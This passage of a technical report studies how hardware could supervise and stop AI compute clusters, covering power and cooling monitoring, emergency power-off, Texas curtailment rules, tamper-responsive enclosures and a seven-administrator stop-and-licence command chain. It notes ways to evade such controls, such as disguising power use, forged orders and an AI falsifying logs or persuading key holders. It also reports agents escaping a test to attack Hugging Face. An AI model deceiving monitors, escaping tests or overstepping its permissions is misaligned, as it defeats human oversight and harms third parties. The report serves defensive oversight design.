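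Power readings are much weaker at distinguishing AI from other heavy computing. A weather or physics simulation on the same GPUs also alternates between calculating and exchanging data, and could produce a similar rhythm. The classifiers that Ansari cites had other data besides power readings. A developer could also disguise this rhythm by filling the pauses with useless calculations or using batteries to absorb the swings. Companies have an innocent reason to smooth their power use too, because large swings strain the grid. Power readings are therefore more useful for checking a declared job than for finding a hidden one.

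### Building controls and cooling

Several separate systems run the building. A building management system controls pumps, chillers and other mechanical equipment, and an electrical power monitoring system collects power readings. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers operate individual machines, and staff monitor and control them through supervisory software known as SCADA.

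Crews warns that many data centres put these controllers on flat networks, which have no internal barriers, and then add remote access. Emerson sells more secure systems, so it benefits from this warning. But the weakness would matter to any supervisory layer that acts through the building's controls, because an attacker who reached the controllers could block or cause a shutdown.

Shutting off the coolant would be a poor way to stop the computation. A GB300 rack puts 118 kilowatts of heat into its liquid coolant, enough to warm 10 litres of water by 10 °C in about 3.5 seconds. Chips slow down when they overheat, but Crews notes that cooling failures can damage hardware that is expensive and difficult to replace.

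Cooling is more useful for monitoring, because the coolant's flow and temperature rise give a second estimate of a rack's power use. Anyone who falsified the electrical readings would also have to falsify the coolant readings to match.

### Emergency power-off

Many data centres have a button near the exit that cuts power to the room. Control PE-10 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a US government catalogue of safeguards, requires an organisation to be able to shut off power in an emergency, to put the shutoff switch where authorised staff can reach it, and to protect it from unauthorised use. The organisation chooses which systems the switch covers, so PE-10 does not require one switch for the whole site. According to Cloudaware's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff (M)(H)*, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies also requires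 switches near more than one exit, with labels and protective covers.

An emergency power-off is meant to protect people and equipment. UpGuard's *PE-10*, a guide from a security company, explains that cutting the power removes a source of ignition, protects firefighters from electrocution, and limits the damage from electrical faults and coolant leaks. Article 645 of the US National Electrical Code requires a way to disconnect both the computers and their dedicated cooling, but only in computer rooms that use the article's more permissive wiring rules. The disconnection must include the UPS batteries, so an emergency power-off of this kind stops accelerators that would keep running through a grid outage.

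Operators worry about someone pressing an emergency power-off button by accident because, according to UpGuard, an unintended power cut can do as much damage as the emergency itself. If one button covered a hall of 100 racks, an accidental press could stop 7,200 accelerators. Covers and keyed guards reduce this risk, but they must not delay someone who needs the button in a fire. UpGuard also lists skipping tests to avoid downtime as a common mistake, so some buttons may not work when staff need them.

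The button could help contain an AI model because it works without the cluster's software. But someone has to be in the building to press it, and it works no matter who presses it. Connecting it to an outside authority would solve both problems but create a worse one, because anyone who stole the authority's credentials could shut down the site. The button also gives an outsider little control over the company that runs the cluster, because the company's electricians can rewire the button.

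### A sudden loss of 130 megawatts

Suppose a supervisor opens the breakers between the backup supply and the racks while one training job is using the whole reference cluster. The job loses everything since its last checkpoint, the saved copy from which it can resume. The size of the loss depends on how often it saves. A standard approximation for the best interval between checkpoints is

√(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

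At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, the cluster would stop about every 37 minutes. If each save takes 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 30 × 2,220) seconds, or about 6 minutes. A sudden power cut would then destroy about 3 minutes of work on average, or 3,600 accelerator-hours.

Restarting is likely to lose far more computing time than the cut itself. Staff have to find out what happened, check the equipment, restore power in stages, restart 18,000 trays and reload the model. If this takes four hours, the cluster loses another 288,000 accelerator-hours, 80 times as much as the cut destroyed. An orderly shutdown saves the 3 minutes of work and probably prevents some hardware damage, but staff still have to do most of the restart.

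Cooling is a smaller problem if the supervisor cuts power to the racks before the pumps. Accelerators stop producing heat when they lose power, so the pumps can safely stop soon afterwards. It is dangerous for the pumps to stop while the racks keep running, so cooling should have separate circuits, and staff should restart it before the racks.

The effect on the grid depends on how many sites disconnect at once. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected from the grid in the eastern United States after a fault on a high-voltage line. The data centres' own controls had moved the load to backup power, and NERC found that the utilities' equipment had disconnected none of it. Many of these controls count voltage dips and switch to backup after three in a minute, and the line's automatic attempts to reconnect itself produced a series of dips. About 1,260 megawatts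 disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours because staff had to reconnect it by hand.

A grid has to match generation to demand at every moment, so losing demand raises its frequency and voltage. In 2024 the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. If the rise is proportional to the demand lost, losing the reference cluster would raise the frequency by about 0.004 hertz, although the effect on local voltage could be more noticeable. One cluster of this size is therefore not a serious danger to a large grid.

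Simultaneous losses are more dangerous because each can cause others. On 22 July 2026, another line failure in Virginia led data centres to disconnect 2,970 megawatts of demand. According to PJM, the region's grid operator, this raised the voltage so much that a second group of data centres disconnected. Demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts in total, equivalent to 29 reference clusters. It was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history. PJM brought generation and demand back within limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

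In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at AWS, attributes such events to thousands of protective devices that companies copied from site to site without coordinating them. A supervisory layer could repeat the mistake if many clusters shut down at once because their licences expired together or they received the same stop order. That could disturb the grid more than the 2026 event did. Expiry times should differ between sites, and a stop order for a whole region should take effect in stages unless the danger is immediate. Clusters also have to return gradually, since a sudden increase in demand is difficult for the grid too, as NERC warns.

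Regulators are already restricting how data centres disconnect from the grid. Webb (2026) reports in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* that Texas's Public Utility Commission voted unanimously in July 2026 for rules meant to prevent cascading outages. These "ride-through" rules require large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances, and Savalia reports that they took effect on 1 August. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards for computing sites by 31 December 2026, and PJM expects NERC's ride-through requirements in 2027. A supervisory device that trips whenever the voltage dips would probably breach such rules.

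The new standards could also help a supervisor. According to Savalia, NERC's draft registration criteria cover high-voltage connections with at least 20 megawatts of total load, including at least 1 megawatt of computing. NERC has also asked grid planners to collect the settings of UPS systems and protective devices. Regulators would then have a list of large computing sites and some knowledge of how each one disconnects, and they could check both against grid data without the AI companies' cooperation.

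### Curtailment under Texas Senate Bill 6

Grid operators sometimes order large customers to reduce their demand, which is called curtailment. Texas has gone furthest in applying this to data centres. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), the party that gives the order is often not the one that operates the switch. Utility Dive, a trade publication, describes a more direct arrangement, in which the grid operator, ERCOT, has the authority to disconnect data centres in an emergency.

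| Provision | Loads covered | Who gives the order | Who reduces the load | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup power or curtailment | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, with backup for at least half their demand | ERCOT directs the utility, which instructs the customer | The customer | "Reasonable notice" |
| Emergency load shedding | Most customers connected at transmission voltage after 2025 | The utility, under its own protocol | Not specified | Not specified |
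| Sharing a site with an existing generator | New large loads that use the generator's power | Depends on the state commission's conditions | Depends on the conditions | Depends on the conditions |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers of at least 75 megawatts | ERCOT | The customer | At least 24 hours |

The reference cluster is large enough for all four provisions to apply. Under the first, ERCOT can act only after it has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market. The customer can then comply by starting its generators, without slowing the accelerators. However, the law does not override emissions limits, which may restrict how long diesel generators can run.

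This provision is still new. In July 2026, ERCOT (2026) listed the threshold for giving notice and the procedures for curtailing these customers as unfinished. The threshold was to take effect after the commission adopted its rule. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission adopted its connection standards on 18 September.

The provision on load shedding comes closest to giving an outsider a physical switch. Load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of customers to prevent the grid from collapsing. Before a utility connects a new customer at transmission voltage, it must have a protocol for curtailing that customer, including any equipment this requires. This applies to customers of any size, except critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. The utility must coordinate with the customer where feasible.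 The law does not specify whether the utility opens the breaker itself or tells the customer to do it. *Texas Senate Bill 6* (Van Winkle, 2025), a presentation by a commission attorney, calls the equipment "remote curtailment equipment", which suggests control from outside the site. The commission had not yet decided whether it needed a further rule.

The commission has applied the provision on shared sites to an AI data centre. The developer, Crusoe, wanted to add a 260-megawatt data centre beside a wind farm that already supplied a data centre of about the same size. According to the law firm White & Case, ERCOT recommended that the two data centres together be able to give up 525.5 megawatts. The companies objected that this counted the wind farm's 265.5 megawatts twice. On 23 July 2026 the commission largely sided with ERCOT, because letting the second data centre run while the first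 was off would defeat the purpose of freeing up power for the grid.

Utility Dive reports that the new site must be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes, by opening a breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice when practicable, and the company may volunteer to respond within 10 minutes. Under this arrangement, the site cannot join programmes that pay for reducing demand. The order's combination of a controlled shutdown and a backup breaker would also suit a supervisory layer.

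Thirty minutes is reasonable for a power shortage but too long for a dangerous model. With GB200 racks running at full rated speed, the reference cluster could perform

1,000 × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ × 1,800 = 6.5 × 10²³ operations

in that time, and a model could copy its weights out of the building many times over if nobody had closed the gateway. A supervisor containing a model would have to cut the network first and then let jobs save, or open the breaker immediately.

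The Texas rules are good evidence that an outsider can make a switch a condition of connecting to the grid, and can require a company to shut down someone else's AI data centre. But ERCOT has an easier task than an AI supervisor would. It wants to reduce demand on the grid, and can confirm the reduction with a meter without knowing anything about the computation. An AI supervisor would also have to meter the generators and know whose work it was stopping. Van Winkle notes that regulators may be dealing with a site's owner or its tenant, and in a rented data centre the tenant may be the one running the model.

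A company can also avoid the grid. Crews reports that long waits for a connection are pushing AI data centres to generate their own power, and that some have no grid connection at all. According to Utility Dive, ERCOT has said that such sites would generally fall outside its connection process, although they may still have to register with the state. An outsider would need a breaker between the generators and the racks, or control over the fuel supply, to shut one down.

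## Enclosures, tamper protection and maintenance

A breaker, a network card or a guarantee processor restrains the company that runs a cluster only if the company's technicians cannot rewire it. An AI model or a remote tenant can reach the hardware only through software, so a locked building with trustworthy staff is usually enough protection against them. Supervisory hardware meant to restrain the owner, who can open any tray, needs physical protection that someone else controls.

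The kind of protection needed depends on whether the owner minds getting caught. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows afterwards that someone opened it, is enough for checking what a developer has already done, because a developer who cheats in secret has to avoid leaving a broken seal. A government that openly leaves an agreement has no reason to hide its tampering, so a promise about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the accelerator before anyone can remove the supervisor.

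Ansari argues that designers should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that full protection against a highly capable adversary will arrive soon, if ever, and treats seals and sensors as one layer of security alongside guards, cameras and random inspections. Seals, cameras and small tamper-responsive security modules are sold commercially, but enclosures for AI accelerators are still proposals or in early development.

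### Where to draw the boundary

The boundary has to contain the accelerator, the supervisory device and the connection between them. It can be as small as a chip or as large as a building.

| Boundary | Fitting it | Cooling | Repair | Accelerators one breach exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Probably needs the chip maker's help | Heat passes through the protective layer, or the layer also encloses the cooling plate | Replace the sealed unit | 1 |
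| Tray | A third party could do it, within standard rack dimensions | Coolant hoses, and in some designs air, cross the boundary | Swap the tray | 4 |
| Rack | A third party could build it around an existing rack | Pipes for 120 kilowatts or more cross the boundary | Open the rack for each failed tray | 72 |
| Hall of 100 racks | Existing walls, doors and cameras do much of the work | No change | Technicians work inside every day | 7,200 |

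Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design because they do not have to fit closely around one accelerator, but they have more surface to guard and more internal parts that can fail. A chip-level enclosure can protect the chip from early in the supply chain, and tampering inside it takes advanced equipment. But it leaves the wiring on the board exposed, so the chip should encrypt whatever it sends out.

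The supervisor's position limits how small the protected boundary can be. A guarantee processor on the accelerator chip could work with a chip-sized boundary, while one on a network card needs a boundary around at least the tray. Sealed trays leave the NVLink connections between them exposed, so the boundary has to enclose the rack unless the GPUs encrypt that traffic. For a breaker or power meter, the boundary has to enclose every cable between the device and the racks, which in practice means enclosing the hall.

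The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes a sheet-metal enclosure for eight racks, meant to stop hidden signals from bypassing network taps. It has maintenance doors, and cables, air and water enter through ducts with at least two right-angle bends. Parts for each enclosure, including power filters and radio equipment, would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The reference cluster would need 125 enclosures, for $4.4 million to $19 million, and guards and inspectors would probably cost more. This is a paper design from three weeks of research, and the cost of the power filters is especially uncertain.

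### Detecting an intrusion

Nuclear inspectors use seals and continuous video, and most data centres already have cameras. Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. MIRI suggests embedding important parts in clear resin full of reflective particles. Inspectors would record the particles' random pattern and check that it is unchanged at the next visit.

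Seals reveal tampering only when someone inspects them, whereas an active sensor can respond at once. The usual sensor is a conductive mesh, a fine wire that winds back and forth through the enclosure's walls. A circuit continuously measures the wire's resistance or capacitance, and a cut or a hole changes the reading. The circuit needs a battery to keep working when someone unplugs the machine.

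Radio waves may suit larger enclosures better. Two antennas inside a case measure how radio waves travel between them, and a computer compares the result with a reference recorded when the machine was known to be intact. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues tested this on a working desktop computer by inserting a 0.3-millimetre needle at 250 points (*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, 2025). The system detected every insertion using a signal 7 gigahertz wide, which could interfere with other radio users, but missed 77% of them using a signal 20 megahertz wide.

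The case contained a panel of 64 switchable reflectors, which the team had kept at one fixed setting. When they tried 50 random settings with the narrow signal, they failed to detect between 36% and 70% of needle insertions, depending on the setting. They also found a way to choose a good setting without knowing where the needle would go. They set the alarm threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms in their own measurements. A data centre would be a harder test, because fans, vibration and temperature changes also disturb the signal.

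A device can also calculate a secret key from the enclosure itself by measuring random manufacturing differences in the walls, such as variations in the electrical properties of a mesh. Cutting the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring this method because it needs no battery to protect a device that is switched off. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that calculating the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. A running machine would still need an active sensor.

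### Erasing keys or disabling the chip

The mildest automatic response is to erase the device's keys. The device can then no longer sign statements, decrypt stored data or join an encrypted cluster. But the accelerator still works, and an owner who has removed the supervisor could use it alone or with others whose supervisors have been removed. To prevent this, designers could encrypt something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware, with a key that is erased when someone opens the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne point out that one leaked copy of the firmware might then unlock every device.

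Permanently disabling the chip avoids that weakness. A third party might add a device to existing accelerators that could burn out essential circuits with stored electrical charge, or a chip maker could build in thousands of one-time switches that make the chip unusable when they close. A speaker at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) argued that physical destruction gives a stronger guarantee than erasing keys.

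Permanent disablement also makes false alarms expensive. If the sensor on each of the reference cluster's 18,000 trays gave one false alarm in ten years, the cluster would have 1,800 false alarms a year, or about five a day. If each one destroyed a tray, the owner would lose 7,200 accelerators a year, a tenth of the cluster. If a false alarm only erased the tray's keys, the supervisor could inspect the tray and load new keys. Permanent disablement is therefore hard to justify unless the layer has to restrain a state that openly breaks its promises.

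False alarms also give a cheater an excuse. Cankaya points out that an alarm does not indicate whether a fault or an attack caused it. If the supervisor accepts every claim of a malfunction, the alarms stop deterring anyone, but treating every fault as a violation would soon wreck an agreement. Cankaya proposes measuring the normal false-alarm rate before deployment and agreeing in advance how to investigate alarms.

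### Getting the heat out

Security modules traditionally sit inside solid walls, but an NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. For Rubin racks, Supermicro specifies even more cooling, at 227 kilowatts per rack, or more than 3 kilowatts per GPU including its share of the other equipment.

Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to let heat out of a protective enclosure. A protective layer can sit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Alternatively, the enclosure can contain the plate too, but then air or liquid has to cross the boundary.

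Liquid cooling is much easier to accommodate than air cooling. If the coolant warms by 10 °C, removing 1,200 watts of heat takes about 100 litres of air a second but only 0.03 litres of water. An attacker could also insert tools through large air vents. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the vents with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, and using radio to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest either running the pipes through the enclosure wall or keeping a closed loop inside, with a heat exchanger at the wall that passes heat to a second loop outside.

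Newer trays happen to suit enclosures better. A GB300 rack still removes about 18 kilowatts of heat by air, so its trays need vents as well as coolant pipes. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin tray as entirely liquid-cooled. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, the tray plugs into the rack without manual cabling, and its only external connections are two coolant hoses. A tray without fans would also disturb a radio sensor less.

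Cooling pipes can carry hidden messages, because sound and electrical signals travel well through metal and water. MIRI suggests letting the coolant fall through air inside a transparent tank, which breaks the column of water and would also expose a cable hidden in the pipe.

### What FIPS 140 Level 4 certifies

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the devices that store and use secret keys. At Level 4, the highest level, a module must detect penetration of its enclosure from any direction and immediately erase its unprotected keys. It must also keep abnormal temperatures and voltages from compromising its security. Certification covers whether a device keeps its secrets from someone who holds it, but gives no assurance that an accelerator beside the device will stop working.

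In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with this rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That cost matters because an owner trying to free the whole reference cluster from supervision would have to repeat the work on 18,000 trays.

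Private Machines has come closest to protecting a whole server, with its ENFORCER SRX1. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server certified to Level 4, under an older version of the standard. An AI tray probably gives off far more heat than the SRX1.

TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, so that attackers cannot steal a model or disable controls on the chip. The company was then recruiting engineers to design the sensor layers and conductive traces, which suggests the design was unfinished. Cankaya and colleagues list TamperSec's enclosures among proposed ways to verify AI use. Neither source reports a test or a certificate, so the security claims remain unproven. A directory run by PL Network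 lists another team, with philanthropic funding, that has shown prototypes of open, tamper-proof hardware at workshops.

### How often a sealed machine fails

Enclosures for small security modules can stay shut for years. AI servers fail too often for that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or

16,384 × 54 × 24 ÷ 419 ≈ 50,000 accelerator-hours per interruption.

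Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) give newer figures from Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or one per 83,000 accelerator-hours at eight GPUs per server. At 100,000 GPUs, they put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes, or one per 30,000 accelerator-hours. The larger job depends on more switches and on links between buildings, which may explain part of the difference. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites another estimate for 100,000 GPUs of one failure every 30 minutes, or one per 50,000 accelerator-hours, which matches the Llama 3 rate.

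| Meta's data | Accelerator-hours per failure | 72-accelerator rack | Four-accelerator tray | Reference cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 GPUs, reported 2026 | 83,000 | Every 48 days | Every 28 months | 21 a day |
| Llama 3, reported 2024 | 50,000 | Every 29 days | Every 17 months | 35 a day |
| 100,000 GPUs, reported 2026 | 30,000 | Every 17 days | Every 10 months | 58 a day |

Many interruptions do not require anyone to open a machine. Of the 678 interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, about 60% involved parts that a technician might have to replace, such as memory, processors, drives and cables. The share that needed replacement is probably lower, because a firmware bug caused many of the drive failures. Restarting the server usually cleared operating system faults. The same machine can cause repeated interruptions, and Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical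 errors to seven servers.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) gives a more direct estimate of repairs. It reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If that rate applies to each tray, 12 to 30 trays a day would fail in the reference cluster, and a rack would have a failed tray every one to three months. The true rate may be lower, because a four-GPU tray has fewer parts than a typical eight-GPU server.

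### Spare capacity

AI developers already keep spare machines. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 60 servers with four in reserve. Hardware problems occurred almost every week. When a server failed, staff replaced it with a spare and restarted training from the last saved copy of the model.

Software can also reduce the disruption from a failure inside a sealed enclosure. Salpekar and colleagues divided a job into groups of several thousand GPUs, so that if one group failed, the others could continue while it recovered. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay per failure from 10 minutes to 3. They calculate that it would raise productive time from 44% to 80%.

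Sealing spare trays inside each enclosure works for a few months but not for years. At IBM's failure rates, a rack of 18 trays would lose about one to three in three months and four to eight in a year. Even two spares per rack would add about 11% to the number of trays, more than the 5% cost increase that Petrie and Aarne think companies would accept to satisfy regulations. They add that spares work better in racks like NVIDIA's, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU networks, where one failed chip can disrupt the routes between others.

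Sealed spare trays on a shelf are cheaper, because any rack can use them. A technician would replace the failed tray with a spare without opening either, and a supervised workshop would do the repair. This makes the tray the most convenient boundary for maintenance, provided that the GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic. If the rack is the boundary, someone has to open it for every swap.

### Supervised opening and resealing

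Supervising the opening of trays requires little labour. StorageReview reports that a GB300 tray takes about 100 minutes to assemble. If a repair takes as long, repairing 20 trays a day would take about 33 hours. With four inspectors watching each repair, the reference cluster would need about 17 inspectors a day on eight-hour shifts. NVIDIA's new tray cuts assembly and servicing time by a factor of 18, so most of the remaining time would be spent on checking and resealing.

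Inspectors could visit once a week instead of every day. Each failed tray would then wait an average of 3.5 days for a visit, and about 70 trays, or 0.4% of the total, would be out of use at any time. If a job needs complete racks, those trays could put up to 70 racks, or 7% of the cluster, out of use. One spare tray in each rack would prevent most of this loss.

Resealing is the more delicate step. Inspectors can replace and record a simple seal in minutes. If the repair changes an enclosure that generates its own key, someone has to register the new key. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues note that a radio sensor can take a new reference measurement, but only in a trusted setting. An owner who resealed a machine alone could record the altered machine as normal, so the supervisor has to be present from when the enclosure opens until it closes.

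Replacement parts also need checking. MIRI proposes X-raying components and comparing them with known good ones, and taking a few machines apart completely. Destroying ten $4 million racks this way would cost $40 million. If the owner had altered 10% of the racks, a random sample of ten would have a 65% chance of including at least one altered rack, but if the owner had altered only 1%, the chance would be below 10%. Cheaper checks on many more machines are better at finding a small number of altered ones.

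If a machine has a tamper-responsive enclosure, the supervisor has to switch off the response before an authorised repair. Anyone who could forge the authorisation could open the machine without triggering the response.

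## How an order to limit or stop is authorised and carried out

Someone who can forge the commands that a supervisory layer accepts can shut down a rival's cluster with a false stop order or keep a dangerous model running with a false licence. The chain of command therefore has to be as secure as the hardware that carries out its orders. Most of this chain has only been proposed for AI, but chemical plants and nuclear reactors have long had shutdown systems with similar steps.

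### From detection to restart

| Step | What happens | Need for separate hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A sensor, program or person notices a problem | Sensors that the supervised software cannot alter |
| Decision | People or agreed rules choose a response | A way to see the evidence and talk that does not run through the cluster |
| Signature | The key holders sign the order | A device that keeps the key |
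| Delivery | The order travels to the machines | Useful against blocking, but the signature already reveals changes |
| Execution | A device checks the signature, then slows or stops the machines | Essential |
| Confirmation | Someone measures whether the computation stopped | A meter or tap that the stopped machines cannot influence |
| Restart | The key holders let the machines run again | The same as for signature and execution |

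Suppose the company running the reference cluster has declared that 40 racks serve customers, but a tap shows them exchanging the kind of data that training produces. According to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), the people in charge then have to work out where the incident comes from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to check that it worked. In this case they might cap the network links of the 40 racks and leave the other 960 alone.

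The key holders sign an order that names the racks, the action and an expiry time. The order needs a number they have never used before, so that nobody can record it and send it again. The key should stay inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without revealing the key. At the racks, the supervisory device checks the signature and applies the cap. Ma and Forzani expect this check to cause most of the delay inside a chip, because their throttle switches in a single clock cycle. People will usually take far longer than the electronics. Finally, the tap should show that traffic has fallen below the cap.

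This example is easy because the supervisor knows which racks to limit. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* considers shutdown fairly simple if the AI runs only in data centres, but lists finding a rogue system's hardware as a separate task. In July 2026, for example, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law professor Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face's defenders ended the attack but could not tell who was behind it. OpenAI did not discover until four days later that the attackers were its own agents. Until then, an outside supervisor would not have known whose machines to stop.

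Stopping the hardware also does not undo what a model has already done. Perez points out that messages, payments and changes to databases remain, and other computers may still carry out instructions the model sent earlier. If the model was doing something essential, another system has to take over. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives driving as an example.

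People may also fail to use a switch that works. Perez had two language models classify reports of AI incidents, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 cases analysed. The missing element was mostly the authority to act when the harm was informational or economic, and mostly the technical means when it was physical or involved AI agents. Even clear authority may not be enough. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it every time. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that current proposals for AI leave open who may trigger a kill switch, what it turns off and when its use is justified.

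### An untrustworthy trigger

A secure switch is of little use if an attacker can control what triggers it. If an ordinary web server controlled licence renewal for thousands of off-switch circuits in each chip, an attacker would only have to take over that server. Ma and Forzani therefore require the whole trigger path to have the same protection as the throttle. The detector matters just as much. If a switch works 99.9% of the time but its detector picks up only 60% of dangerous behaviour, the system stops about 60% of it.

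An AI model could also deceive the detector. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that breaks into a few hundred organisations while sending falsified logs to the company that runs it. The company's monitoring shows nothing wrong, so nobody gives an order. Power meters and network taps would help because the agent cannot rewrite their readings, though they reveal much less about its intentions than logs do.

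A shutdown can also be triggered when it shouldn't be. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had merely changed their display name to match the owner's. Requiring signed orders prevents this kind of impersonation. But a signature proves only that someone used the right key, so a key holder can still be deceived into signing a harmful order.

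Attackers target industrial safety equipment. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found Triton, malware designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A supervisory layer for AI would attract similar attacks, so its firmware needs as much protection as its keys.

### Guillotine's chain of command

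The most complete command design is Guillotine, an architecture that Mickens and colleagues have proposed but nobody has built. It would need new processors, and the paper gives no measurements of speed or security.

Guillotine's supervisory cores can pause a core that runs the model, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time or turn it off. The model's cores have no direct connection to GPUs, storage or the network. To use one of these, the model writes a request into shared memory and alerts a supervisory core, which examines the request and carries it out if it is reasonable. The hardware limits how often the model can send alerts, so that it cannot overwhelm the supervisory cores.

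Administrators can use a control console to put the model at one of six isolation levels. The console connects to the supervisory cores over its own wiring.

| Level | What happens | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model works normally under monitoring | Nothing |
| Probation | The supervisor restricts inputs and outputs or keeps more detailed logs | New settings |
| Severed | The model loses all inputs and outputs, but its cores stay on so that staff can examine its memory | New settings |
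| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnecting the cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables | Replacing the cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines and the systems that support them | Rebuilding the site |

A detector in the supervisory software monitors for misbehaviour and sends alarms to the console, which can then move the model to a stricter level of restrictions. The supervisory software can tighten the restrictions by itself but cannot relax them. Three of the seven administrators can also tighten them, but relaxing them takes the agreement of at least five. The administrators' votes pass through a hardware security module.

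The console and the supervisory cores also exchange heartbeats, regular signals that show each is still working. If either misses one, the system goes offline. This is safe, but ordinary computer memory loses its contents without power, so a single broken wire could erase the evidence staff would need to find out what the model was doing. A better response to a missed heartbeat might be to sever the model first and take it offline only if the signal does not return.

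The detector is the weakest part of the design. Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box that the rest of the system has to rely on, and only sketch how it might work. If a model can behave badly without setting it off, the six levels help only when an administrator notices the problem some other way.

### The vote of seven

The voting rule makes it much easier to restrict a model than to release it. Suppose an attacker has compromised each administrator with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The attacker needs five of them to relax the restrictions wrongfully. The chance of having at least five is

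21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.000006,

or 6 in a million. The numbers 21 and 7 count the ways to choose five or six administrators out of seven. Wrongful tightening takes only three, and the chance of having at least three is

1 − 0.95⁷ − 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ − 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.004,

or 4 in a thousand. Wrongful tightening is therefore about 600 times as likely as wrongful relaxation. This is sensible if releasing a dangerous model is far worse than interrupting a harmless one.

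Administrators can also cause harm by refusing to vote. If three refuse, they can keep a harmless model shut down, because only four remain and it takes five votes to relax a restriction. Five would have to refuse to block a justified restriction. The two probabilities are the same as before, so the rule is also much better at preventing administrators from blocking a stop than from blocking a restart.

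These figures depend heavily on the administrators deciding independently. If five of the administrators work for the same company, one instruction from its management may be enough to release the model. Administrators with different employers may still see the same false readings or hear the same persuasive story. Even a 1% chance that one deception convinces all seven would raise the chance of wrongful relaxation to about 1%, some 1,700 times the figure for independent administrators.

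Colgan and colleagues argue that several human safeguards could fail together because an adversarial system persuaded, deceived or coerced the people involved, and a capable AI model might well try to do this. Adding more administrators does little to prevent it if they all rely on the same information. It would be more useful to choose administrators with different employers and have some of them check separate instruments, ideally with one person at the site reading the meters directly. Some proposals would divide the vote between governments, but according to Ansari nobody has designed such a scheme in detail.

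### Licences and stop orders compared

A vote decides whether the key holders sign a stop order or a licence. That choice determines what happens when something goes wrong with the chain of command.

| Event | If the hardware needs licences | If the hardware waits for a stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Network outage | It stops when the current licence expires | It keeps running, and no order can reach it |
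| Destroyed signing key | It stops after the last licence expires and cannot restart | It keeps running, and nobody can order it to stop |
| Stolen signing key | The thief can keep it running | The thief can stop it |
| Absent operator of the layer | It stops, unless renewal is automatic | It keeps running |

Licences that last for days leave time to deal with a network outage. If the usual connection stays down, Petrie suggests sending licences by satellite or carrying them in on storage devices. But a longer licence also gives a dangerous model more time after the operator of the layer refuses to renew it. With GB200 racks at full rated speed, the reference cluster could perform

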